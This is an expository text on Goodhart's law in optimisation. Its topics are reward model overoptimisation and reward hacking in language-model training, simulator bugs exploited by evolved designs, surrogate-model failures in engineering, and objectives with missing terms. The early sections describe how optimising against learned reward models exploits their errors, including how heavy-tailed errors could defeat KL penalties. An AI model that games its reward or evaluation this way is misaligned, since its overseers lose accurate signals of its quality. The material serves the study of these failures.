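Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true value changes as a search grows stronger. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the "gold" score. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons between answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised against the small models while tracking the gold score. Their numbers are dated because they used the GPT-3 family of language models, but later researchers have kept the set-up.

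They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence* between the optimised system and the original. This is the average, over the optimised system's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. For best-of-n it has an exact formula. Sampling once gives every score quantile u a density of 1, while taking the best of n gives it a density of nuⁿ⁻¹, so

KL = E[ln(n uⁿ⁻¹)] = ln n + (n − 1)E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

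because ln u averages −1/n for the winner. A best-of-1,000 search has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats (units based on natural logarithms), and a best-of-60,000 search has 10.0.

With d = √KL, the gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to earn a higher score. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

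Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their gold scores took longer to fall, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In a post about GPT-3-era systems, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats in tasks such as summarisation before the true objective began to fall.

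Independent normal noise can't explain that fall, because with such noise the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Kwa and colleagues considered heavy-tailed errors as another explanation. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and used one of those models to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and a search for unusually high-scoring sequences found only small rewards. They concluded that the errors were probably light-tailed but depended on the true value, so that answers with large errors also tended to be bad. A sample of this size cannot rule out rare heavy-tailed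 errors among more than 10^2,000 possible sequences.

Light tails matter for a common safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence that discourages large changes from the original model. Suppose the trained model produces outputs that score above t with probability c/t. These outputs add about c to its average score, however large t is. If the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, such outputs were not extremely rare, and the KL divergence needed to raise their probability to c/t shrinks to zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues use this to show that a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the original while being no more useful than before.

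The gold score in Gao's experiments is itself the output of a reward model, so the experiments measure the gap between two reward models and leave out the gap between a reward model and what people want.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) extended the curves by repeating the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n searches up to n = 8,192. A square-root-logarithmic formula fitted the results well across model sizes, levels of preference noise and optimisation methods.

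*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a theorem under which true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes a rise followed by a fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which also allows true reward to keep rising.

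Average true value has a single turning point as the number of samples grows only if true value varies with score in a fairly simple way. Suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of score, and those in the top 0.1%, are worth 1, and all others are worth nothing. The formula for Q gives an average true value that climbs to 0.61 at three samples, drops to about 0.05 at 45 and recovers to 0.99 at 5,000. A developer who saw the early drop could not tell from the curve that it would recover.

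Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback delays the decline. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd·ln k to the final gold score. Because this gain is logarithmic in k, each extra round adds less than the one before. The 2026 survey reports that a later analysis of repeated retraining also found diminishing gains.

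### Scores that never mislead

A simplified score that ignores some distinctions between designs could still be safe if it never ranked a worse design above a better one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues studied when this is possible for reward functions, which score a policy's behaviour. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other, and *unhackable* otherwise.

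One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and whose owner values the three rooms equally. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

The two-room reward stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns a reward of 1, and its work is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten earns only 0.9, but its work is worth 1.9.

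Their main theorem shows that this happens in general. It covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. Policies may choose actions at random but must follow the same rule at every step, and the set of policies must contain an *open set*. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any combination, and still give a policy in the set. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy in it the same expected reward, then they rank the policies identically. This follows because a policy's expected reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. If no small change raises one linear function while lowering the other, the two must increase in the same direction.

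The theorem still applies to the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones, since both contain open sets. It doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, where every reward function forms an unhackable pair with another that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two of the policies differ in how often they take some action in some state.

The theorem rules out a simplified score that is perfectly safe, but a search can tolerate some misranking. A pair is hackable if the score misranks two policies by any amount, even if no search would find them. Under the 2ε guarantee, a score may misrank many designs as long as each mistake is small. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and propose a version that ignores misranked policies whose true values differ by less than ε.

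### Stopping before the decline

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested how often an imperfect reward does harm. They generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states, and paired each true reward with proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. They then optimised the proxies with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

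Their explanation is geometric. The possible policies, described by how often they take each action in each state, form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward function is an arrow pointing in the direction of increasing reward. If the proxy and true arrows are less than 90 degrees apart, moving along the proxy arrow inside the solid also raises the true reward. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and follow the surface, which still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy arrow, so the risk grows as optimisation continues.

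This gives a rule for when to stop. If the true arrow lies within an angle θ of the proxy arrow, a step at an angle φ to the proxy arrow is safe as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. With θ = 30 degrees, the program should stop once its path has turned more than 60 degrees away from the proxy arrow.

The stopping rule prevented every decline in true reward in the experiments, but it also reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It stops as soon as any reward function within θ of the proxy could fall, even if the true one would have kept rising. If the true reward is further than θ from the proxy, the guarantee fails, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. The million-design search has the same difficulty, because an engineer would need to know how common the fault is and how much damage it would do to work out that stopping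 at about 800 designs is best.

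## Faults in simulators and learned models

Engineers rarely know in advance how many faults a simulator contains, and they often discover one when a search returns a design that depends on it. Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures have many such stories, which for years they mostly told one another. Joel Lehman and others collected first-hand accounts in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), and in several of them the winning design exposed a bug that nobody had noticed. Because the contributors picked surprising cases, the collection is good evidence of how a search can exploit a fault, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

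Most faults in hand-built simulators are coding errors, numerical errors, missing physics or use outside the range that someone has tested.

### Coding errors

In one story from the collection, programs played tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. A blog summary, also titled *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* (2018), explains that one program computed the coordinates of its moves with an exponential function, so it could play very far away. An input of 20 gives a distance of about 485 million squares. Opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include each new move. A square board of that width has more than 10^17 cells, so the opposing programs ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the game. The search scored programs by their wins, so it kept the one that made these distant moves.

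*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes how Robert Feldt, a software researcher, evolved controllers for a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable. Controllers scored well if they put little force on the aircraft. Some braked so violently that the force was too large for the computer's number format and the stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator gave a perfect score to landings that would have killed the pilot. Because the error was largest for the most violent controllers, a stronger search led to some of the worst possible designs.

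Coding errors are at least easy to repair. Once Feldt knew about the overflow, he could correct the calculation and run the search again.

### Numerical errors

A simulator with correct equations and code can still compute the wrong answer, because it divides time into steps and space into cells. In the collection's best-known example, a project evolved swimming creatures in a simulator that used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each time step. This worked well for typical motion, but the winning creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors accumulated and gave them what the blog summary calls "free energy".

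A weight on a spring shows where the energy comes from. Let x be its position, v its speed, h the time step and ω the number of swings per second multiplied by 2π. One step of Euler's method gives

x′ = x + hv and v′ = v − hω²x.

The energy per unit of mass is E = (v² + ω²x²)/2. Substituting the new values, the cross terms cancel and leave

E′ = (1 + h²ω²)E.

Each step of the simulation adds energy to the spring, whereas a real spring's energy would stay constant. With a step of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4% more energy per second, which the drag of water would easily hide. A weight that swings ten times a second multiplies its energy by about 50 each second. Halving the step halves the growth rate, but a creature can restore it by twitching 1.4 times as fast, so a smaller step only makes the fault harder to exploit.

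Contact between bodies causes similar trouble when a simulator checks for collisions only at the end of each step. In another case from the collection, simulated creatures pushed parts of their bodies into the floor between checks, and the force that pushed them back out gave the creatures extra energy. Suppose a foot with a mass of 0.1 kg moves down at 2 metres per second and the step is 5 milliseconds. The foot can be a centimetre below the surface before the simulator detects it. If the simulator treats the floor as a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, this depth adds 0.1 joules of stored energy to the 0.2 joules the foot already had from its motion. A creature that stamps often enough can use the added energy to travel.

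Meshes usually cause smaller errors. Kamola optimised a bend in a waveguide, a metal pipe that carries microwaves in equipment such as radar. The search adjusted three dimensions of the bend to reduce the reflected signal. When it enlarged a detail slightly, the simulator sometimes added a row of cells to the mesh, and the score jumped even though the shape had hardly changed. A finer mesh produced more but smaller jumps. A search for the best score will tend to stop on the favourable side of a jump.

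Iterative calculations that stop when the answer is close enough also add noise. Near the best settings for the power plant, Kamola's performance index was about 1.65 and varied by about 0.00001. That is far too small to make a bad setting look good, but it can ruin a gradient estimate. If two scores are each wrong by 0.00001 and the settings are 0.0001 apart, the estimated slope can be off by 0.2. His gradient estimates varied so much that a simple steepest-descent method failed, and he switched to a method that only compares scores. Schwabacher and colleagues, who worked on racing yachts and supersonic aircraft, warned that gradient methods assume smooth functions, which realistic simulators tend not to provide. Numerical noise mostly wastes the engineer's time. The error in the swimming simulator was much more harmful because the creatures could make it arbitrarily large.

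### Missing physics

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, tested candidate circuits on a physical chip instead of in a simulator. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes his search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz signal. Software could rewire the chip's logic cells, and the search was limited to 100 cells and no clock. A computer loaded each candidate onto the chip and measured its output.

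After several thousand generations, the search produced a circuit that separated the two signals almost perfectly. Only about a third of the cells mattered. Several of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They presumably affected their neighbours through the power supply or stray electrical coupling. A digital designer's model treats each cell as a switch and omits such effects, so a search using it would have scored the circuit poorly and discarded it.

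Missing physics can therefore hide good designs as well as promote bad ones. Hiding a good design does little harm if the search can find another that is nearly as good, as in the bound by Buckman and colleagues. Thompson's search also exploited the test conditions. The circuit performed worse on a different part of the same chip and depended on the temperature. The measurements were real but covered only one patch of silicon, and a manufacturer would want a circuit that works on every chip.

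Physics missing from a simulator does more damage when it makes a design look better than it is, which often happens with robots. Roboticists call the difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in the world the *reality gap*. Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey studied it in *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), using a small two-wheeled robot called the Khepera. They measured how its motors and sensors behaved, built a simulator from the measurements, and evolved small neural networks to steer the robot around obstacles or towards a light. They evolved the networks with different amounts of random noise in the simulator, then loaded the best ones onto the real robot.

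Simulated and real behaviour matched very well when the simulator had about as much noise as the robot, and less well when it had none or too much. In a noise-free simulator, a winning network can rely on a sensor giving exactly the same reading every time the robot reaches a certain spot. If the simulator is too noisy, a network can come to depend on the noise itself, for instance to jolt the robot out of a corner where it would otherwise get stuck.

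Jakobi later proposed a cheaper approach in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997). The designer first lists the few features of the world that the behaviour needs and models them roughly. Everything else in the simulator is doubtful, so the program gives it new random values in every trial. If w stands for those values, a controller x earns the average score

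Ū(x) = E[U(x, w)].

Designers can discourage controllers from exploiting a simulator's errors by listing the features it may get wrong and varying them between trials. A trick that works for only one setting in ten then keeps only a tenth of its benefit. In one test, a Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on one side and had to turn towards that side at a junction. Controllers evolved in a very crude simulator did this reliably on the real robot. The method depends on the designer's list, because a controller can still exploit an error that stays the same in every trial.

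### Use outside the tested range

The power plant simulator that Kamola used was built for a trained operator, who would not try dangerous or nonsensical combinations of settings, but an optimiser tries them all the time. When Kamola plotted slices of the search space, he found that the settings at which the simulator failed formed scattered patches and isolated points, some of them right beside usable settings. When the simulator failed, it either gave an error message or never finished running. He could not tell whether the cause was a mistake in the code or the model, or a state in which the real plant would have to shut down.

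Kamola changed the optimiser and left the simulator as it was. In the first stage of the search, discarding failed trials or keeping them with a very bad score made no difference. For the final stage, he changed the method to step back towards the best working design found so far if other moves kept failing. On a simplified plant with nine variables, this lowered the average index from 1.862 to 1.759, where lower is better, and cut the number of evaluations from 608 to 483.

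The same method then found settings for the full plant that specialists considered reasonable. These settings sent as little water as possible to the less efficient boilers and generated electricity from all the steam on its way to the factory. The search left the simulator's working range many times. It still succeeded, probably because the simulator returned no score in those cases, which made the failures obvious and kept the search from choosing those settings.

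A surrogate model fitted to data gives no such warning. It is a formula, and it returns a number for any design at all.

### How a search leaves the training data

Engineers often have a fixed set of measured designs and cannot afford more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the common way to search in that situation. Given N designs xᵢ with measured values yᵢ, the engineer fits a neural network f by minimising its average squared error,

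(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

The program then uses gradient ascent to raise the network's prediction,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇f(xₜ),

where η sets the size of each move. After a fixed number of moves it returns the last design. No measurement enters the second stage, so nothing corrects the network if it is wrong about the designs along the way. Kim and colleagues call the result *objective hacking*.

The engineer normally checks the network on held-out examples, which are measured designs not used in the fitting. A network can do very well on this check and still fail in the search. Suppose a design has one variable x between 0 and 3, and its true value is V(x) = 4x − x⁴. The best design is x = 1, with a value of 3. All the measured designs lie between 0 and 0.5, where x⁴ is at most about 0.06, so the data lie almost on a straight line. The best-fitting line, 3.9x + 0.01, has a typical error of 0.008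 on held-out examples, while the values run from 0 to 1.9.

The line rises everywhere, so gradient ascent keeps increasing x. At x = 1 the prediction is 3.9 and the true value is 3, which is still a good design. At x = 2 the prediction is 7.8 and the true value is −8. The program stops at the edge of the search space, x = 3, with a prediction of 11.7 and a true value of −69.

When a model has several variables, a search can move outside the data even while each variable stays within its usual range. Suppose every measured design has two equal dimensions, a and b, and the true value is a + b. The formula 10a − 8b then fits all the data perfectly, including the held-out examples. If each dimension can range from 0 to 10, a search for the highest value of this formula returns a = 10 and b = 0. The formula predicts a value of 100 for this design, but its true value is 10, and the best design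 is worth 20. Dimensions in real data are rarely exactly equal, but engineers tend to vary them together in sensible proportions, so the data contain little evidence about other combinations.

Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, give the algebra for problems in which the goal is to match a target. Let a be a design, F(a) its true response, S(a) the surrogate's prediction and u* the response that the engineer wants. Write Δ(a) = F(a) − S(a) for the surrogate's error. Then

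‖F(a) − u*‖² = ‖S(a) − u*‖² + 2⟨S(a) − u*, Δ(a)⟩ + ‖Δ(a)‖².

The left side is the real mismatch, and the first term on the right is the mismatch that the optimiser minimises. When that term reaches zero, the middle term is also zero, and the real mismatch equals ‖Δ(a)‖². A design that matches the target perfectly according to the surrogate therefore misses it in reality by the surrogate's full error at that design, and the search does nothing to keep that error small.

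They tested this on flow through a porous material, such as water through rock. The task was to find a pattern of permeability (how easily fluid passes through each point) that produces a given pattern of pressure. They trained a surrogate on 6,000 examples and tried several searches on 100 new targets.

| Method | Relative error in pressure | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search from a random start | 0.876 | 757 |
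| Gradient search from a generative model's proposal | 0.134 | 9.416 |
| Random sampling guided by the surrogate | 0.038 | 0.477 |
| Generative model alone | 0.037 | 0.507 |
| Gradient search confined by a generative model | 0.023 | 0.236 |

The generative model had learned to produce patterns that resemble the training examples. In the last row, the search adjusted that model's input instead of the pattern itself, so it could only reach patterns of that kind. The first and last rows use the same surrogate, but their relative errors differ by a factor of 38. The paper does not report the surrogate's held-out error, but the good results in the lower rows would hardly be possible if the surrogate were inaccurate on ordinary patterns.

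The failure was much milder in a second version of the problem, where the permeability in the data took only two values. A random start gave a relative error of 0.052, compared with 0.011 for the confined search. The paper gives no reason for the difference. One plausible reason is that permeability could vary over a much wider range in the first version, so the gradient search could go further wrong.

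### Inductors

Engineers have seen the same failure when designing *on-chip inductors*, the tiny metal coils in 5G and car-radar circuits. *HFORD* calls it an "optimization illusion", in which the returned layout matches its target almost perfectly on the surrogate but misses it widely in a full electromagnetic simulation. Its example is the coil's quality factor, which is higher when the coil wastes less energy. The predicted and simulated curves have similar shapes across the frequency range, but the simulated peak is far enough from the predicted one to miss the target.

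A learned model is least reliable near the limits of performance because it has the least training data there. If an engineer picks layouts at random, most of the responses cluster around common values and few come near the best achievable. A search for an outstanding coil therefore moves into the range with the fewest examples. *HFORD* picked only half of its training layouts at random. For the other half, the program looked for layouts whose predicted response was as far as possible from every response already in the set, and ran the full simulation on each one before adding it.

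A surrogate that works in reverse, from the wanted response to a layout, can also fail by averaging different valid layouts. For example, coils with two and three turns may both meet a specification, but a network trained to minimise its squared error will average them to two and a half turns, which is unusable. In *HFORD*, layouts from a network of this type missed their targets by 12.9% when simulated again, compared with 2.7% for a network that predicts several possible layouts with their probabilities.

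Engineers accept these risks because surrogates save a lot of time. In one example, the surrogate-based method took 0.03 hours to design an inductor with a quality factor of 27.5, while a genetic algorithm took 29 hours and reached 24.9. A full simulation checks each finished layout, and the search resumes if the layout fails.

### Laser pulses for fusion

In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of fusion in which lasers compress a pellet of fuel within about three billionths of a second. Small changes in how the laser power rises and falls greatly affect the result. The team ran a million simulations with a program called LILAC and trained a surrogate model to predict twelve outcomes, such as the energy released. Its average error on held-out simulations was 1.4%.

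The researchers first tried optimising directly on a surrogate, describing each pulse by twelve numbers. The search often produced pulses unlike the training data, and the surrogate's predictions for those pulses were unreliable. The resulting pulses missed the wanted outcomes by 10%, while pulses from a generative model missed by 1.93%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because both figures come from surrogate predictions, so they don't measure how far the surrogate was from LILAC. The researchers attribute the gap to the twelve numbers, which leave out fine detail in the pulse.

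In a second, more informative experiment, the team took 60 pulses that already performed well and used two generative models to propose versions meant to yield 10% more energy. For each pulse, they generated 20 candidates and kept the one with the highest predicted gain. The chosen pulse had to have a predicted gain of at least 10%, use no more laser energy than the original and keep a similar frequency pattern. They then ran the chosen pulses through LILAC.

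| Model that proposed the pulses | LILAC error on ordinary test pulses | Mean yield gain in LILAC after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 2.07% | 17.74% |
| LSTM | 2.01% | 2.79% |

A diffusion model builds a pulse by removing noise in stages, while an LSTM network generates it one time step at a time. On ordinary test pulses the two were almost equally accurate, with the LSTM very slightly ahead. When the team asked for pulses better than the known ones, the diffusion model beat the target, but the LSTM fell more than seven percentage points short of the gain the surrogate had predicted. Neither the surrogate's 1.4% error nor the two models' test scores indicated that this would happen.

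The diffusion model's result also shows that a search on a surrogate can work very well. Of its selected pulses, 86% exceeded the 10% target in LILAC. But LILAC is itself a simulator, and it models the implosion in only one dimension, so it leaves out any lopsidedness in the pellet's collapse. When the team retrained the surrogate on some of 300 real laser shots, its error on the rest was 8%. They have not yet fired any of the new pulses.

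### Radio-frequency layouts

*Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (Liang, Frei and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of a surrogate and its simulator. In the study, a diffusion model drew metal patterns on a circuit board 8 mm square. Each pattern had to reflect and transmit signals in a specified way from 1 to 20 GHz. The diffusion model and the surrogate had both learned from about 1.26 million simulated boards.

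Even with that much data, the surrogate's predictions of mismatch for generated boards correlated poorly with the full simulator's results, especially for boards that nearly met their targets and for unusual targets. On 250 ordinary targets, the diffusion model alone gave an average mismatch of 0.322. When the program also followed the surrogate's gradient, the mismatch fell by only 1.5%, to 0.317. On 50 unusual targets, the improvement was 3.1%. When the full simulator chose among proposed changes during generation, the improvements rose to as much as 21.2% on ordinary targets and 19.8% on unusual ones.

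The team then separated the two jobs that a surrogate can do, which are proposing changes and choosing among them.

| Source of the proposed changes | Chosen by | Average mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | – | 0.322 |
| Random | Surrogate | 0.326 |
| Random | Simulator | 0.282 |
| Surrogate's gradient | Surrogate | 0.287 |
| Surrogate's gradient, or random if that fails | Simulator | 0.261 |

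Using the surrogate to choose among random changes gave slightly worse results than making no changes, but using its gradient was much more useful, even without the simulator. Surrogate error therefore cannot fully explain the 1.5% figure. The weaker method altered the image of the board while the diffusion model was generating it, whereas the methods in the table moved and resized metal rectangles, so some of the difference must come from how the program applied the changes.

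A search that uses the full simulator can exploit errors in that simulator. Liang and colleagues noticed that their boards often had the metal shifted sideways relative to the ports, the points where the signal enters and leaves. In one reference board the ports sit on the right edges of the metal strips, and in the generated board they sit on the left. Liang and colleagues regard this shift as a sign of creativity. It may be a good alternative or a side effect of how the simulator represents a port, and only measurements on a manufactured board could show which.

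### When a better held-out score helps

An engineer can try to fix a surrogate that has misled a search by making it more accurate. Whether this works depends on how much the surrogate improves for the designs that the search can reach. In the example with V(x) = 4x − x⁴, she could replace the straight line with a more flexible curve, still fitted to designs between 0 and 0.5.

| Fitted curve | Typical held-out error | Returned design, x | Predicted value | True value |
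|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.0083 | 3 | 11.7 | −69 |
| Quadratic | 0.0024 | 3 | 8.5 | −69 |
| Cubic | 0.0003 | 1.26 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Quartic | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The quadratic cuts the held-out error by more than two-thirds, but the search still returns the worst design in the space. The cubic finds a good design and the quartic finds the best one. They succeed because the true value is a quartic and the data contain no noise, so a close fit inside the measured range carries over to the rest of the design space. A surrogate built on the correct physical law can have the same advantage, but an engineer has much less reason to expect it from a general-purpose neural network.

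A surrogate can also score well on held-out designs overall but rank the good ones poorly. Suppose its errors are typically a fifth as large as the spread of true values, and independent of them. Across all designs, predictions and true values have a correlation of 0.98. Among a group of good designs whose true values are only a tenth as spread out, the correlation is 0.45. This probably partly explains why the circuit-board surrogate did worst on boards close to their targets. A more accurate surrogate does help here, but its errors must be small compared with the differences among the best designs, which is a much stricter requirement than a high overall score.

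A held-out score may also overstate a model's accuracy because of how the data was made. Engineers often create training data by making small changes to designs that already work, and then split the data at random, so some held-out designs are near copies of training designs. To address this, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues ran a stricter test that held back whole groups of similar fuel pellets. The error of their diffusion model rose only from 1.93% to 2.02%, so it worked well on new pellets. However, the test still used pulses from the existing data and did not cover pulses designed to outperform them.

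Held-out accuracy is more useful if the search has to stay among designs like those in the test. In the study of porous materials, Yang and colleagues prove that the real mismatch of the returned design is at most

(mismatch of the best design) + Kδ + 2ε.

Here ε is the surrogate's largest error on any design the generative model can produce, δ is the distance from the best design to the nearest one the model can produce, and K limits how fast the surrogate's prediction can change from one design to the next. The proof also requires the surrogate to be accurate to within ε at the best design, an assumption the paper does not list. The 2ε is the same as in the guarantee for a score with limited error, but the limit no longer has to hold for every conceivable design. This guarantee adds the term Kδ because a generative model that stays close to familiar designs may be unable to produce the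 best one.

The guarantee depends on the surrogate's largest error, but a held-out score is normally an average, so a surrogate that scores well can still be badly wrong about a design that looks familiar. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work on chip manufacturing in which researchers searched for layouts that a surrogate would get wrong. They used a generative model to restrict the search to layouts that resembled real chip designs, and the surrogate still failed on the layouts they found.

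The most informative test set consists of designs that the optimiser has returned. By simulating or building a sample of them, an engineer can measure the surrogate's error on the kind of designs she might use, and she can add the results to the training data before searching again. A better score on this kind of test is good evidence that the surrogate has improved for her purpose. But the next search, on the retrained surrogate, may return different kinds of designs, so she will need to test a new sample.

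## Faults in the objective

Even with a perfect simulator, error remains if the objective the engineer specified differs from what she wanted. This difference caused all of the error in the thin-walled bracket tubes, because their score did not account for denting or welding.

### Missing terms

A design program usually changes things its objective doesn't mention, because a design has limited material, money and space, and the program can take these from anything the objective doesn't count. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. In the model, the world has L attributes, and the owner's true value V rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once. The model expresses this limit as a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 on the state s, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible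 value, called its floor. The score U depends on only some of the attributes.

Their first theorem states that if the search settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were still higher, the program could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a listed attribute, and raise the score, so the search would not have finished.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its owner cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so V is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the score is the sum of those two. Suppose all the floors are zero, and the site starts with 1 on each listed attribute and 7 on each unlisted one. That uses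 up all the resources, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. The table shows what happens if the program raises the two listed attributes together.

| Each listed attribute | Each unlisted attribute | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises to 20, its maximum, and then falls below its starting value. The program continues past the best state because the score is still rising there. The last step has the worst trade-off, adding 0.14 to the score while reducing the true value by 1.9.

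The damage stops at 14.1 only because the floors are zero. By their second theorem, the loss has no such limit if, for any level u, the possible states worth at least u form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The search is then sure to end below any given level if an unlisted attribute has a low enough floor.

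For example, suppose a design has two attributes, a and b, and its true value is V = a + b. The constraint is eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2, and the program starts from a = b = 0. If the score counts only a, the program can never raise it above ln 2, or about 0.69, but it will lower b as far as possible to approach that limit. If b cannot go below −10, the true value ends at about −9.3, and if b cannot go below −100, it ends at about −99.3.

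A missing term does no such harm when each gain in a listed attribute fully offsets the loss in the missing one. If the constraint were a + b ≤ 0, with a listed and b missing, a program that wasted nothing could raise a and lower b forever, and the total would stay at zero. The damage comes from diminishing returns, where each further unit of a listed attribute uses more resources or matters less to the owner. Most things people want from a design probably have diminishing returns.

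The model also assumes that the program can move resources freely among all the attributes, which is rarely true in real design. A program that shapes a bracket can make it harder to weld or let it block the wall socket, but it can't affect the owner's friendships. An objective has to cover only what the program can change within its search space, so a wider search space requires a longer objective.

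### The fusion generator

Some terms are missing from an objective because nobody thought of them. John Wentworth, who writes about how to make AI systems do what people want, describes such a case in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. He imagines asking a future language model for a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The generator works as intended. He puts the plans online, and soon people everywhere have cheap, clean power. But the design is also easy to turn into a bomb, and people will eventually work this out. He could have learned this by asking the model, but he didn't think to ask.

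The simulator in this story is accurate enough for the model to predict the bomb as well as the power output, and the plans meet every requirement that Wentworth stated. Nobody can recall the plans once the whole world has copied them, whereas the owner of a bad bracket can take it down.

A reader asked Wentworth what would happen if the user asked the AI a broader question, such as whether sharing the plans was a good idea, or asked it which questions to ask. Wentworth replied that this would fail for several reasons, any one of which would be enough. If the user can't judge the AI's technical reasons for calling the design safe, asking the right question gains him little. People also tend to trust a source on subjects they don't know, even after catching its mistakes on subjects they do. An AI trained to suggest good questions may learn to suggest whatever its trainers rate highly. The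 user can also only learn from mistakes that leave him able to try again, and acting once on malicious advice could do permanent damage.

These reasons are strongest when the AI's answers might be wrong or dishonest. In Wentworth's story, the model would have answered the question about bombs truthfully, so a broad question might well have worked. But to answer "Is this a good idea?" well, the AI must judge the plans by everything the user cares about, which requires the complete objective that the user was unable to write down. Wentworth similarly concludes that the more complex the problems an AI can handle, the more it needs its own model of what people want.

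He also argues that safety shouldn't depend on users remembering to ask. He tells a story about an aeroplane whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side, so pilots coming in to land kept retracting the gear by mistake. A small rubber wheel on one of the levers solved the problem. A designer only has to fix such a problem once, whereas users would have to avoid the mistake every time. If each user forgets a vital question 1% of the time, the chance that all of them remember it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, for a hundred users and about 0.004% for a thousand.

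One commenter thought this too pessimistic, because accident rates have probably fallen for centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and if they keep falling fast enough, the total number of future accidents will stay small. That hope is reasonable for accidents that people survive and study, but less so for a single publication that gives everyone a bomb. Another commenter said the scenario was about the misuse of dangerous technology and involved no misaligned AI. This matters for choosing a remedy, such as controlling who can use the model, but the objective still gave a perfect score to plans that Wentworth would not have wanted.

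### When a proxy does harm

Engineers often know what they want but measure something easier. In *Constructing Goodhart*, Wentworth asks when optimising such a proxy gives worse results than not optimising at all. His example is the story of Soviet nail factories, whose managers were told to maximise the number of nails and so produced huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. The number alone is a good guide for deciding how many machines to run, because extra machines affect the value only by adding nails, but it is a poor guide for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould gives more nails but also smaller ones.

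Almost every proxy leaves out something that matters, but Wentworth argues that optimising a proxy close to the goal will probably still bring an improvement, at least at first, if the network of causes and effects and the starting settings are both random. For example, if the proxy is the number of nails produced, a change that raises the number is as likely to improve the nails' size as to spoil it. If the random starting mould makes nails too large to be useful, a smaller mould improves both their number and their size.

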